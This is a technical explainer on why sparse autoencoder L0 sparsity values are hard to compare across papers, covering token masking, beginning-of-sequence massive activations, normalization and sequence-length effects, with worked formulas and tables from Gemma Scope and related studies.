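# Why reported sparse autoencoder L0 values are hard to compare

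## What an L0 value measures and how it is computed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal state at each token as a short list of active units. The usual measure of that list's length is L0, the average number of active units per token. The average is taken over a chosen set of tokens, but papers quote L0 as a single number belonging to the network, much like a parameter count.

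### Activations, autoencoders and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. Many SAEs work on these residual stream activations. Others work on the output of a single attention or feed-forward (MLP) block.

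Single entries of an activation are hard to interpret, because one entry tends to respond to many unrelated things. The hypothesis behind SAEs is that an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, each direction standing for something the model represents. An SAE is an attempt to learn that stock. It has two halves, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, call the encoder and the decoder. The encoder maps the activation $\mathbf{x}$ to a vector $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$:

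$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(U\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{a})$$

Here $U$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{a}$ is a vector of learned constants, and $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder has a matrix $D$ and constants $\mathbf{b}$ of its own, and turns the vector back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$$

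The vector $\mathbf{x}$ has $d$ entries and $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ has $M$, where $M$ is much larger than $d$. Each of the $M$ entries is a latent. The columns of $D$ are the learned directions, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a few columns, each scaled by the value of its latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of between about 16,000 and one million latents. It calls the learned unit a "latent" to distinguish it from a "feature", which the language model itself may or may not represent. Older papers, including *Jumping Ahead*, use "feature" for both.

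Training minimises the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ while something holds down the number of active latents. The two aims pull against each other, since a longer list of latents makes for a better reconstruction. What holds the number down depends on the activation rule $\sigma$, and four rules are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training adds a penalty on the sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty), because a plain count gives no gradient to learn from. The side effect is that all values shrink.
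- JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its value before the rule applies (its pre-activation) exceeds a learned threshold. Each latent has its own threshold, and values above it pass through unchanged.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes everything else.
- BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so one token can use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. After training, a single fixed threshold takes over from the competition within the batch.

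### From one token to an average

Take one token and count the latents that are active on it. This per-token count is the "L0 norm" of the vector $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, the number of its non-zero entries, and the name L0 comes from there. The figure in a results table is the mean of such counts. Written out with every part showing:

$$L_0 = \frac{\sum_t m_t\, N_t}{\sum_t m_t}, \qquad N_t = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > c\right]$$

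Here $t$ runs over all tokens passed through the model, and $m_t$ is 1 if the evaluator keeps token $t$ and 0 if not. $N_t$ is the count for token $t$. The bracket is 1 when latent $i$'s activation on that token exceeds the cut-off $c$, and 0 otherwise. Papers normally print the shorter form $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$, which is correct but leaves most of the evaluator's choices implicit, such as which tokens to keep.

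There are four of these decisions, and the token mask $m_t$ is the most visible. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, exclude padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens before averaging. Models often have extreme activation values at the start-of-sequence token (massive activations), and its per-token count can differ greatly from that of ordinary text.

Sequence length is easy to forget because it has no symbol of its own in the formula and enters through $t$. An evaluator who cuts text into pieces of 64 tokens averages only over positions 1 to 64, so no token has more than 63 tokens of context before it. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, most of the tokens averaged come after position 64.

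The cut-off $c$ is usually zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, state that a latent is active if its value is above 0. A higher cut-off lowers L0 by excluding weakly active latents from the count. A JumpReLU SAE also has a learned threshold that a latent has to exceed, but changing that threshold changes the SAE and its reconstruction, whereas changing $c$ only changes which latents are counted.

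L0 also depends on the activations $\mathbf{x}_t$, which come from running a model on some text. An SAE trained on activations from web pages can be applied to activations from source code, or from a chat-tuned version of the same model, and L0 can still be computed for each token. The average over these tokens need not match the average on the original text.

The choice of tokens can change the mean L0 because the number of active latents varies widely from token to token. Bussmann and colleagues plotted these counts for a BatchTopK SAE and found one active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Start-of-sequence tokens form a separate peak at the low end of the distribution.

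### The same number as a sum of firing frequencies

L0 also has a second reading, which is often the more useful one for working out why a value moved. The formula above adds up latents within a token and then averages over tokens. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sum_t m_t\,\mathbf{1}\left[f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > c\right]}{\sum_t m_t}$$

where $p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$, the share of kept tokens on which it is active. So L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies of all the latents. A toy SAE with five latents, evaluated on four tokens, shows both routes (1 means active):

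| Latent | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Per-token count | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | |

The per-token counts average to 8/4 = 2, and the frequencies in the last column also sum to 2. Latent A, active everywhere, contributes exactly 1, as much as the other four together. Masking out token 3 lowers L0 to 4/3, although the SAE has not changed at all. (The identity still holds after masking, provided the frequencies come from the same three tokens. Frequencies and an L0 taken from different samples of text need not add up.)

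Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, use this identity to explain why JumpReLU SAEs keep some high-frequency latents. The L0 penalty in training is exactly proportional to the mean firing frequency, so the penalty is the same whether all latents fire rarely or a few fire constantly and the rest fire less to compensate. High-frequency latents therefore survive whenever they help reconstruction. For the same reason, two SAEs with a reported L0 of 50 can have very different frequency distributions.

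Real SAEs contain such latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. It lists several latents from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B that raise or lower the odds of next tokens beginning with a particular letter. The seven dense ones, for R, M, T, D, I, U and C, have frequencies between 0.11 and 0.16. These frequencies sum to 0.99, so the seven latents together add almost 1 to L0. Three rarer latents in the same list each fire on 0.6% of tokens and together add less than 0.02.

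It is harder to determine how much of a typical L0 comes from dense latents, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues give an upper limit on how many there are. In their SAEs with 131,072 latents, fewer than 0.06% fire on more than a tenth of tokens, which is at most 78 latents. In an SAE with 78 such latents, they would contribute at least 7.8 to L0, and all the SAEs in that comparison had an L0 below 100. A tiny fraction of the dictionary can therefore account for a noticeable part of L0. If how often those latents fire depends on position or on the kind of text, L0 will depend on it too.

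### Sparsity-fidelity curves

Any SAE can reconstruct activations better by using more latents, so a reconstruction score means little without the L0 at which it was measured. Researchers therefore make their main comparison with a sparsity-fidelity curve, which has L0 on its horizontal axis. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to fix the architecture and dictionary size, train a series of SAEs at different sparsities, and plot reconstruction quality against L0 for each. Their main measure of quality is the rise in the language model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation. A second measure is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation. One architecture beats another if its curve shows better reconstruction quality at the same L0.

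Comparisons at the same L0 are fragile because they depend on how each team counts active latents. If one team's counting rule gives lower values than another's for identical SAEs, its curve shifts to the left and looks better even though no SAE has improved. The same difference in count matters more when L0 is low. If one team counts an always-active latent and the other excludes it, an L0 of 20 changes by 5% and an L0 of 200 by 0.5%. The metric on the vertical axis is also an average over tokens, so a change of mask or text can move it too, but not necessarily in the direction that would compensate.

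Researchers already try to match L0 when they compare architectures. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare SAEs at an L0 of exactly 128. Only TopK can hit a chosen value exactly, so they interpolated between trained SAEs for the other rules. Bussmann and colleagues object that the evaluation in *Jumping Ahead* used the nearest available SAEs, some of which differed significantly in sparsity. Both approaches assume that L0 is on a common scale, which is fair within one paper that uses one evaluation script.

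Other measures of SAE quality besides reconstruction also vary with L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations, to more than 200 SAEs and report that many of the scores correlate strongly with sparsity. They advise anyone proposing a new method to train SAEs at several sparsities, with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Otherwise an apparent gain may only reflect a different L0. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a higher L0 had mixed effects. It made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns, but made the effects of removing a single latent more concentrated. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) makes the stronger claim that an SAE trained at an incorrect L0 learns incorrect features.

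However, Karvonen and colleagues call the curve a necessary but not sufficient test. They point to a degenerate case that Gao and colleagues had also noted, in which an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but explain nothing.

### A measured L0 is not the k or the target

Papers and model releases also label SAEs with numbers that look like L0 values but are training settings. How close these settings are to the measured L0 depends on the activation rule.

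TopK keeps the $k$ latents with the largest pre-activations on every token, so with $c = 0$ the per-token count is $k$ as long as those pre-activations are all positive. Gao and colleagues, whose code adds a ReLU after the selection, say that they almost always are for reasonable values of $k$. Masking the start marker or changing the text therefore leaves a TopK SAE's L0 at $k$. On a sparsity-fidelity plot, a token mask can shift the points of the other rules horizontally but not the TopK points.

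BatchTopK keeps an average of exactly $k$ latents per token in each training batch. But a user of the finished SAE does not want the result for one token to depend on which other tokens share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest surviving value in each of several batches and use the average of those minima as a fixed threshold from then on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes BatchTopK in this way, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its SAEs like this. The latter calls the thresholded version "equivalent", which seems too strong, because nothing keeps the average at $k$ once the threshold is fixed, and text that produces larger pre-activations will produce a higher L0. The value of $k$ is a good guess at the L0 on text like the training text, but the actual L0 still needs to be measured.

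The original form of JumpReLU has no setting for L0. It has a penalty weight $\lambda$, and L0 is a result of training with that weight. Bussmann and colleagues had to search for weights that would bring their JumpReLU SAEs near an L0 of 16, 32 and 64. They settled on 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for GPT-2 Small and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 for Gemma 2 2B, so a weight used on one model is evidently a poor guide to L0 on another.

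Later versions aim at a value directly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor release for Gemma 3, penalise the squared distance between the per-token count and a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

Training weighs this penalty against reconstruction error, so the mean count can settle somewhat above or below the target $L_0^\star$. (Averaged over tokens, the squared term equals the squared gap between the mean count and the target plus the variance of the counts, so the penalty as written also discourages tokens from differing much in how many latents they use.) In their evaluation, McDougall and colleagues vary the target to produce a range of SAEs, then measure the mean L0 of each separately. The labels on the released files are coarser. The model card for Google's *gemma scope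 2 4b it* groups the SAEs by target into "small" (10–20), "medium" (30–60) and "large" (60–150), and refers readers to the configuration file stored beside each SAE's weights for its exact L0.

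## Beginning-of-sequence and attention-sink tokens

Tokenizers usually put a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS), which carries no meaning, in front of every text. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, BOS makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens averaged, but including it can still raise an SAE's L0 by a few latents to several hundred, or lower it by less than one. The effect depends on how large the model's activation is at that token and whether the SAE's training data included it.

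### Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention is the part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It consists of many parallel heads, and each head's weights over the tokens it can read sum to one. A head with nothing useful to copy must still assign its weight to some token, and in most models it goes to the first one. A token that receives weight this way is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink as a token that receives far more attention than average while contributing very little meaning, and gives the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token as its example for language models.

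In a massive activation, a few of the thousands of entries in a token's vector are several orders of magnitude larger than normal, which gives the vector a very large norm (length). An SAE takes this vector as input, not the attention weights, so L0 is affected by massive activations rather than by attention sinks themselves. The two usually occur on the same tokens, but massive activations can shrink without sinks becoming less common. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one design choice at a time. Replacing the standard normalization with a function that squashes each entry separately cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 153, while their measure of how common sinks are rose from 46% to 61%.

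Sun and colleagues also found that, in the models they examined, one or two early blocks write extreme values into the residual stream. Because the stream is a running sum, the values stay there until a late block adds roughly the same values with the opposite sign. Massive activations are therefore confined to the intermediate layers. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) had already described this for Llama 2 13B, where the feed-forward block of layer 3 writes a vector of large norm at BOS that lasts until the last few layers. Sun and colleagues attribute the large values to the eighth of that model's 80 blocks. Each layer has two blocks, so this is the feed-forward block of the fourth layer. It is probably the same block, with the 2024 paper counting layers from zero.

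The early feed-forward block works as an amplifier. For each affected entry $k$, its output is roughly

$$\lambda_k\,(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{h})^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the token's normalized input, $\mathbf{s}$ is a direction that all the affected entries share, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. Because of the square, a token that lines up twice as well with $\mathbf{s}$ gets four times the output. Most tokens barely line up with it at all.

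The first token can attend only to itself, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Attention therefore applies the same fixed matrix to its vector in every text, and in trained models this matrix turns the vector towards $\mathbf{s}$, almost regardless of which token it is. Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations. The same items rarely did so at later positions.

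The amplifier that acts on the first token can also act on full stops and newlines in mid-text. Their vectors are unusually large after the early normalization steps, which makes several heads attend mostly to the token itself, much as a first token can attend only to itself.

The BOS token is always the same and can attend only to itself, so its activation is identical in every text that begins with it. The number of SAE latents active on it is therefore constant for a given model and SAE, and a single prompt is enough to measure it.

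### What a very large vector does to an encoder

Write the activation as $\mathbf{x} = r\,\mathbf{u}$, where $r$ is its norm and $\mathbf{u}$ is its direction, a vector of length one. Let $\mathbf{w}_i$ be the encoder weights of latent $i$ (a row of $U$), $a_i$ its learned constant, or bias, and $\theta_i$ its learned threshold, which is zero for a ReLU SAE. The latent is active when

$$r\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}) + a_i > \theta_i, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{u} > \frac{\theta_i - a_i}{r}.$$

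The weight term grows with $r$, but the bias and the threshold are fixed. For example, a latent with $\theta_i - a_i = 2$ might match the input only very weakly, with $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0.02$. At a norm of 50, the weight term is 1 and the latent is inactive. At a norm of 1,000, the weight term is 20 and the latent is strongly active, even though the input's direction has not changed.

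As $r$ grows, the right-hand side of the inequality approaches zero, so in the limit every latent whose weights point even slightly towards $\mathbf{u}$ is active. If the weights had random directions, that would be half the dictionary. A latent whose bias exceeds its threshold is active by default, but a large input can switch it off if its weights point slightly away from $\mathbf{u}$.

Scaling every input to unit norm removes the effect of norm, because $r = 1$ for all tokens and only direction matters in the inequality. BOS also has an unusual direction, so its count can still differ from that of ordinary text. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes an equivalent setup for its SAEs on GPT-2 Small, whose inputs all have a norm of $\sqrt{768}$, the square root of the model's width.

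Dividing the whole dataset by one number does not have this effect. Lieberum and colleagues train on activations divided by a fixed scalar, chosen so that the mean squared norm is one. A token with fifty times the typical norm keeps that ratio after scaling. Both procedures are called "normalization", so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether BOS can inflate the count.

TopK SAEs are immune for a different reason, which is that their count cannot exceed $k$ on any token. BatchTopK does not limit the count on a single token, and after training it uses a fixed threshold that behaves like the one in the inequality above when the input is large.

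### Two counts from Gemma Scope SAEs

In the Hugging Face thread *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi asked why a Gemma Scope SAE had more active latents than its label indicated. The SAE, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, has about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 68 listed in its file name. On the user's single 83-token prompt, the first token had 5,245 active latents, about a third of the dictionary. The other 82 tokens had between 56 and 155, with a mean of 105.0. Including the first token raises the mean to 166.9.

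These counts come from only one user's prompt, run on the chat version of the model with an SAE trained on the base version. Google gave that mismatch as the explanation for counts above 68 on the other tokens. The user counted latents with values above 1, so the usual cut-off of zero would give the same counts or higher ones. The post does not show the tokens, but the first is presumably BOS, since the user was adapting a tutorial for these SAEs and Gemma's tokenizer adds BOS by default.

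Wu (2024), in *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, removes two of these doubts. Wu's notebook reproduces part of the Gemma Scope tutorial on the base model, Gemma 2 2B, with a layer-20 SAE labelled 71, and it prints the tokens. The first one is BOS, and it has 7,017 active latents, some 43% of the dictionary. The other 13 tokens average 72.1, very close to the label. Include BOS and the average is 568. (Wu also counts values above 1.)

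Shares of 32% and 43% are not far below the 50% that random directions would give, which fits the explanation that the vector is so large that thresholds hardly matter. No later token in either prompt comes close to the first token's share, so the first token accounts for the whole excess.

It is a little surprising that Gemma shows the effect so strongly, because Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each attention and feed-forward block as well as the input. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, that arrangement reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Lieberum and colleagues left BOS out of the training data for the Gemma Scope SAEs, so perhaps even a smaller spike is enough to produce the effect.

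### How sequence length dilutes the first token

An inclusion error of 62 latents, as in the thread, or 496, as in Wu's notebook, is specific to a short prompt. Let $N_1$ be the count on the first token, $\bar N$ the mean count on the others, and $T$ the number of tokens in the sequence. Then

$$L_0^{\text{with}} = \frac{N_1 + (T-1)\,\bar N}{T} = \bar N + \frac{N_1 - \bar N}{T}.$$

Including the first token therefore shifts L0 by $(N_1 - \bar N)/T$. Doubling the sequence length halves the shift. Applied to the two examples:

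| | Thread (9B, chat) | Wu (2B, base) |
|---|---|---|
| Count on the first token | 5,245 | 7,017 |
| Mean count on the others | 105.0 | 72.1 |
| Tokens in the prompt | 83 | 14 |
| Shift at the prompt's own length | 61.9 | 496.1 |
| Shift at 128 tokens | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| Shift at 1,024 tokens | 5.0 | 6.8 |

The last two rows assume that $\bar N$ would be the same in longer text, and each uses a value from a single prompt. $N_1$ is more reliable because it is constant if the token is BOS, and it largely determines the result. Even if the true $\bar N$ in the thread's case were 70 instead of 105, the shift at 128 tokens would be 40.4.

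At 1,024 tokens, counting BOS shifts L0 by 5% for the thread's SAE and 9% for Wu's. These shifts are modest, but they matter when two curves lie close together. At 128 tokens, the thread's SAE would have an L0 of about 145 with BOS and 105 without, and Wu's would have about 126 and 72. An SAE evaluated on short sequences with BOS counted could look nearly twice as dense as the same SAE with BOS masked.

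A reader who knows $N_1$ and $T$ can also use the formula to convert an L0 that includes BOS into one that excludes it, so reporting the BOS count next to L0 would save readers from guessing it. If the evaluator packs several documents into one sequence, or if full stops and newlines also have large counts, the formula generalizes to $q\,(N_{\text{out}} - \bar N)$, where $q$ is the share of tokens affected and $N_{\text{out}}$ is their mean count.

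### When the SAE has trained on the first token

The large counts above come from SAEs whose training excluded BOS. When training includes BOS, the loss strongly favors reconstructing it well, because squared error grows with the square of the norm, and a vector thirty times as long as usual can produce nine hundred times the error. BOS is also easy to reconstruct, since its vector is the same every time and a single latent with a decoder column pointing along it can account for most of the reconstruction. Activating the remaining latents would only reduce sparsity, and the encoder can keep them all inactive by giving their weights a slightly negative dot product with that direction.

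This fits the low peak that start-of-sequence tokens form in Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE. Including such tokens lowers L0 by at most $\bar N/T$, because a count cannot go below zero. For an SAE with a mean of 50 on ordinary tokens, that is 0.4 at 128 tokens and 0.05 at 1,024. If start-of-sequence tokens activate many latents instead, they raise L0. The limit on that increase depends on the size of the dictionary, and the shift could be a thousand times larger.

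One latent described in a forum report fits the same pattern. Eoin Farrell, answering questions on LessWrong about SAEs he had trained on GPT-2 Small, listed a latent that is active on every token except BOS, with a firing frequency of 0.992. This is consistent with the sequence length of 128 given by his questioner, since one BOS per sequence leaves 127 of 128 tokens, or 0.9922. The latent adds 0.992 to L0 when BOS is included in the average and exactly 1 when BOS is masked. Farrell does not say how many other latents are active on BOS, so his report does not establish that the total there is low. He also wondered whether to remove BOS in training.

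In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) come closest to directly measuring L0 with and without these tokens. They trained SAEs on base and chat versions of the same models, then applied each SAE to both. Under 1% of activations had extreme norms, but these greatly inflated the average L0 when the SAE came from the opposite model. The researchers therefore excluded these activations from most evaluations, but for some SAEs they also published results that included them.

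On the chat version of Mistral 7B, the SAE trained on that model has an L0 of 101 with or without the outliers, while the SAE trained on the base model has an L0 of 126 without them and 170 with them. Qwen 1.5 0.5B shows the same pattern. On its chat version, including the outliers raises the chat SAE's L0 from 27 to 28 and the base SAE's from 18 to 46.

A huge norm alone is not enough to inflate L0. The same outliers leave one SAE's average L0 unchanged but raise another's by 44, depending on whether the encoder learned to handle those vectors. Outliers make up 0.22% of tokens in the Mistral chat model, so a rise of 44 implies about 20,000 active latents on each outlier, out of about 131,000. For Qwen, the same calculation gives around 16,600 out of 32,768, which is almost exactly the half of the dictionary expected in the limit.

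These comparisons remove all high-norm tokens at once, so they do not isolate the effect of BOS. They also apply an SAE to a model it was not trained on. The Gemma 2 2B case uses an SAE on the model it was trained on, and the SAE's training data lacked BOS tokens.

### Masking by identity, by position or by norm

An evaluator who wants to keep these tokens out of the average has to decide how to recognise them. The list that Kissane and colleagues compiled of their outliers shows why the choice is awkward. They scaled activations so that the average norm was the square root of the model's width, set a limit for each model, and looked up which tokens exceeded it:

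| Model | Norm limit | Share of tokens above it | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 50 | 0.05% | all BOS |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 50 | 0.17% | 29% BOS, 71% others in the first 10 positions |
| Gemma v1 2B, base and chat | 300 | 0.19% | all BOS |
| Mistral 7B | 200 | 0.19% | 63% BOS, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 200 | 0.22% | 53% BOS, 46% newlines |

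Masking by identity means dropping every token with a given label, usually BOS, EOS and padding. It is the easiest rule for another team to copy because it is simple to state and drops the same tokens for every SAE. It removes every outlier on Gemma v1, but on Mistral 7B Instruct it leaves nearly half of the outliers in the average. If newlines and BOS had equal counts there, a BOS mask would remove only about 23 of the 44 extra latents, and an SAE with a true L0 of 126 would have a measured L0 of 147.

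The rule also fails when no BOS is present. Some evaluators cut long documents into pieces without adding a BOS to each one, so a piece can start with an ordinary word. Nearly every vocabulary item produces massive activations in first position, and the mask misses them when the first token isn't a BOS. When several documents share one sequence, the mask also drops any BOS in the middle, even though its activation may be normal. Little information about ordinary text is lost this way.

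Masking by position drops the first token or first few tokens of each sequence, regardless of what they are, so it works even when the BOS token is missing. It doesn't remove attention sinks later in the sequence, such as a newline at position 40, and dropping only the first token would miss the 71% of outliers in the Qwen chat model that are not BOS. Dropping the first ten would catch those, but in sequences of 128 tokens it discards 8% of the data, nearly all of it ordinary text. The method also requires counting positions from the first real token, since padding may come before it.

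Chat templates need a variant of this rule. For their SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained on every position except the fixed prefix that opens the user's turn, because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document. A list of special tokens might miss part of such a prefix, but a rule based on position covers all of it if its length is known.

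Masking by norm addresses the cause directly, because it excludes any token with an extreme vector, whether BOS, a newline or something else, at any position. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the limit. Kissane and colleagues used limits of 50 for Qwen, 200 for Mistral and 300 for Gemma. These are about 1.6, 3.1 and 6.6 times the models' average norms, so they do not follow from a common rule. They applied the limits in evaluation, whereas Gemma Scope excluded tokens in training by identity and by template. Kissane and colleagues say that ignoring these tokens is not an ideal solution, since one would like an SAE to work on every activation.

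A norm limit that works at one layer may also fail at another. Massive activations appear after an early block and vanish near the end, so a norm rule drops the first token from the middle layers and keeps it in the outer ones. L0 values for different layers are then averages over different tokens. Newer architectures make this worse. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that mix layers of ordinary attention with layers of linear attention. In these models, the massive activations peak just before each ordinary-attention layer and can shrink in between. In one 1.3-billion-parameter design with ordinary attention in every twelfth layer, the sink token's largest entry fell between peaks to an average of 18% of the weaker neighbouring peak. With ordinary attention in every third layer, it fell only to 78%.

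Some models hardly need the rule. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares a small model, Pythia-410M, with a version with gated attention output. During training, the largest entry, averaged over layers, grew to 320.0 in the ordinary model but never exceeded 69.4 in the gated one. A limit between those values would remove tokens from the ordinary model but none from the gated one.

Unlike the other rules, a norm limit tends to remove tokens with high counts, because norm and per-token count are linked through the encoder, as the inequality above shows. Lowering the limit can therefore lower L0 even after the true outliers are gone. Evaluators who use a norm limit need to report it and the share of tokens removed so that others can reproduce the average.

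## Token position and sequence length

The number of active latents on an ordinary token can also depend on the token's position in the text. When it does, L0 depends on the length of the evaluated sequences, even after masking BOS and every other outlier. Few researchers have measured this effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, L0 rises only from 50 to 55 in texts of 8,192 tokens. On GPT-2 Small, it rises steeply beyond 128 tokens, the sequence length used to train the SAEs.

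### The position curve

Let $n(t)$ be the mean per-token count at position $t$, averaged over many texts. If every sequence has $T$ tokens, then

$$L_0(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} n(t).$$

The position curve plots $n(t)$ against $t$, and L0 is the average of $n(t)$ up to position $T$. If the curve is flat, L0 does not depend on sequence length.

In a hypothetical example, the number of active features per token rises linearly from 40 at position 1 to 80 at position 100, then stays at 80. The average L0 is about 53 for sequences of 64 tokens, 64 for 128 tokens and 78 for 1,024 tokens. Going from 128 to 1,024 tokens raises L0 by 21%, even though the SAE, the kind of text and the mask are the same.

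The first 100 tokens in this example fall short of the final level by 20 latents each on average, or 2,000 in total. For any sequence of at least 100 tokens, therefore,

$$L_0(T) = 80 - \frac{2000}{T}.$$

Every curve that levels off gives a formula of this form, and the correction shrinks as $1/T$, as does the shift from counting BOS. Length therefore matters most for short sequences. Doubling from 64 to 128 tokens raises the example's L0 by 22%, while doubling from 512 to 1,024 raises it by less than 3%.

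Papers rarely print a position curve, but a reader can recover part of one from two L0 values for the same texts at different lengths. The mean count between positions $T_1$ and $T_2$ is

$$\frac{T_2\,L_0(T_2) - T_1\,L_0(T_1)}{T_2 - T_1}.$$

With the example's values at 128 and 1,024 tokens, this gives 80, as it should.

Comparing L0 across token positions requires the same texts at every position. Only long documents reach late positions, and these tend to be books, reports or source files, so a curve of L0 against position drawn from documents of mixed length partly reflects the kind of text. Cutting long documents into equal pieces avoids this, but the model then processes the first token of each piece without context, however many tokens came before it in the document.

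A TopK SAE has the same L0 at every token position by construction. L0 can drift with position only in SAEs that use thresholds, including TopK and BatchTopK SAEs that switch to a threshold after training.

### Why the count might change along a text

The first ordinary token has almost nothing before it, so its activation can represent little beyond the token itself. By position 500, the activation may also represent the topic, the language, the speaker and other information from the earlier text. If each of these needs its own latent, L0 should rise with position.

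Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for this explanation in *Priors in Time*, though they measure activations rather than latents. They ran two pretrained models on samples from the Pile, a large public text collection. At each position, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary from one text to another. This dimension rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal with the same statistics at every position. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens could also account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation, so much of the information in a late token's activation comes from its context.

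Intrinsic dimension describes the spread of activations across many texts, while L0 counts the latents active on a single token. A rise in intrinsic dimension makes a rise in L0 plausible but does not guarantee it, because late tokens in different texts could activate different latents without each token activating more of them.

Lubana and colleagues also argue that SAEs assume the same sparsity at every position, because the training objective treats each token separately and identically. How strictly this assumption constrains an SAE depends on its activation rule. TopK fixes the number of active latents per token, so any extra complexity late in a text has to appear as reconstruction error. A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE has the same sparsity penalty at every position, but it can still activate more latents wherever they improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

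The count can also change because some latents track position. To find these among dense latents, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly the activation pointed along each latent's decoder direction, over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and correlated this with the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole context. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, and latents that track position in the whole context occur throughout the model. Only the whole-context latents should tilt the position curve much. Sentences and paragraphs start at different places in different texts, so the effects of latents that track them largely average out.

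Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small were always the same across SAEs trained in different ways, and that the activation of both depends on token position. One activates increasingly later in the context and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other activates more towards the beginning, excluding the first position, and is active on about 35%. Because these trends run in opposite directions, their effects on the total count partly cancel.

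The firing frequency of a positional latent depends on sequence length. A latent that is active from position 40 onwards fires on 39% of tokens in 64-token sequences, adding 0.39 to L0, but adds 0.96 in 1,024-token sequences. No single latent can add more than 1, so a rise of 40 like the one in the invented example would take at least 40 latents. A handful of positional latents could not produce it, so a large rise would have to come mostly from latents that represent content, or from an encoder that has stopped working properly.

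### Evidence from within the training length

There is little evidence on how the number of active latents changes within the training length. The measured L0 curves for GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B, covered below, include these positions, but the researchers who drew them mostly discuss longer texts. Joseph Bloom, who released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 Small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), said in the discussion under the post that he had noticed, "anecdotally", that the number of active latents sometimes increases over a prompt. He added that balancing reconstruction and sparsity would plausibly be much easier for SAEs trained on short prompts. He gave no numbers and did not say how common the increase is.

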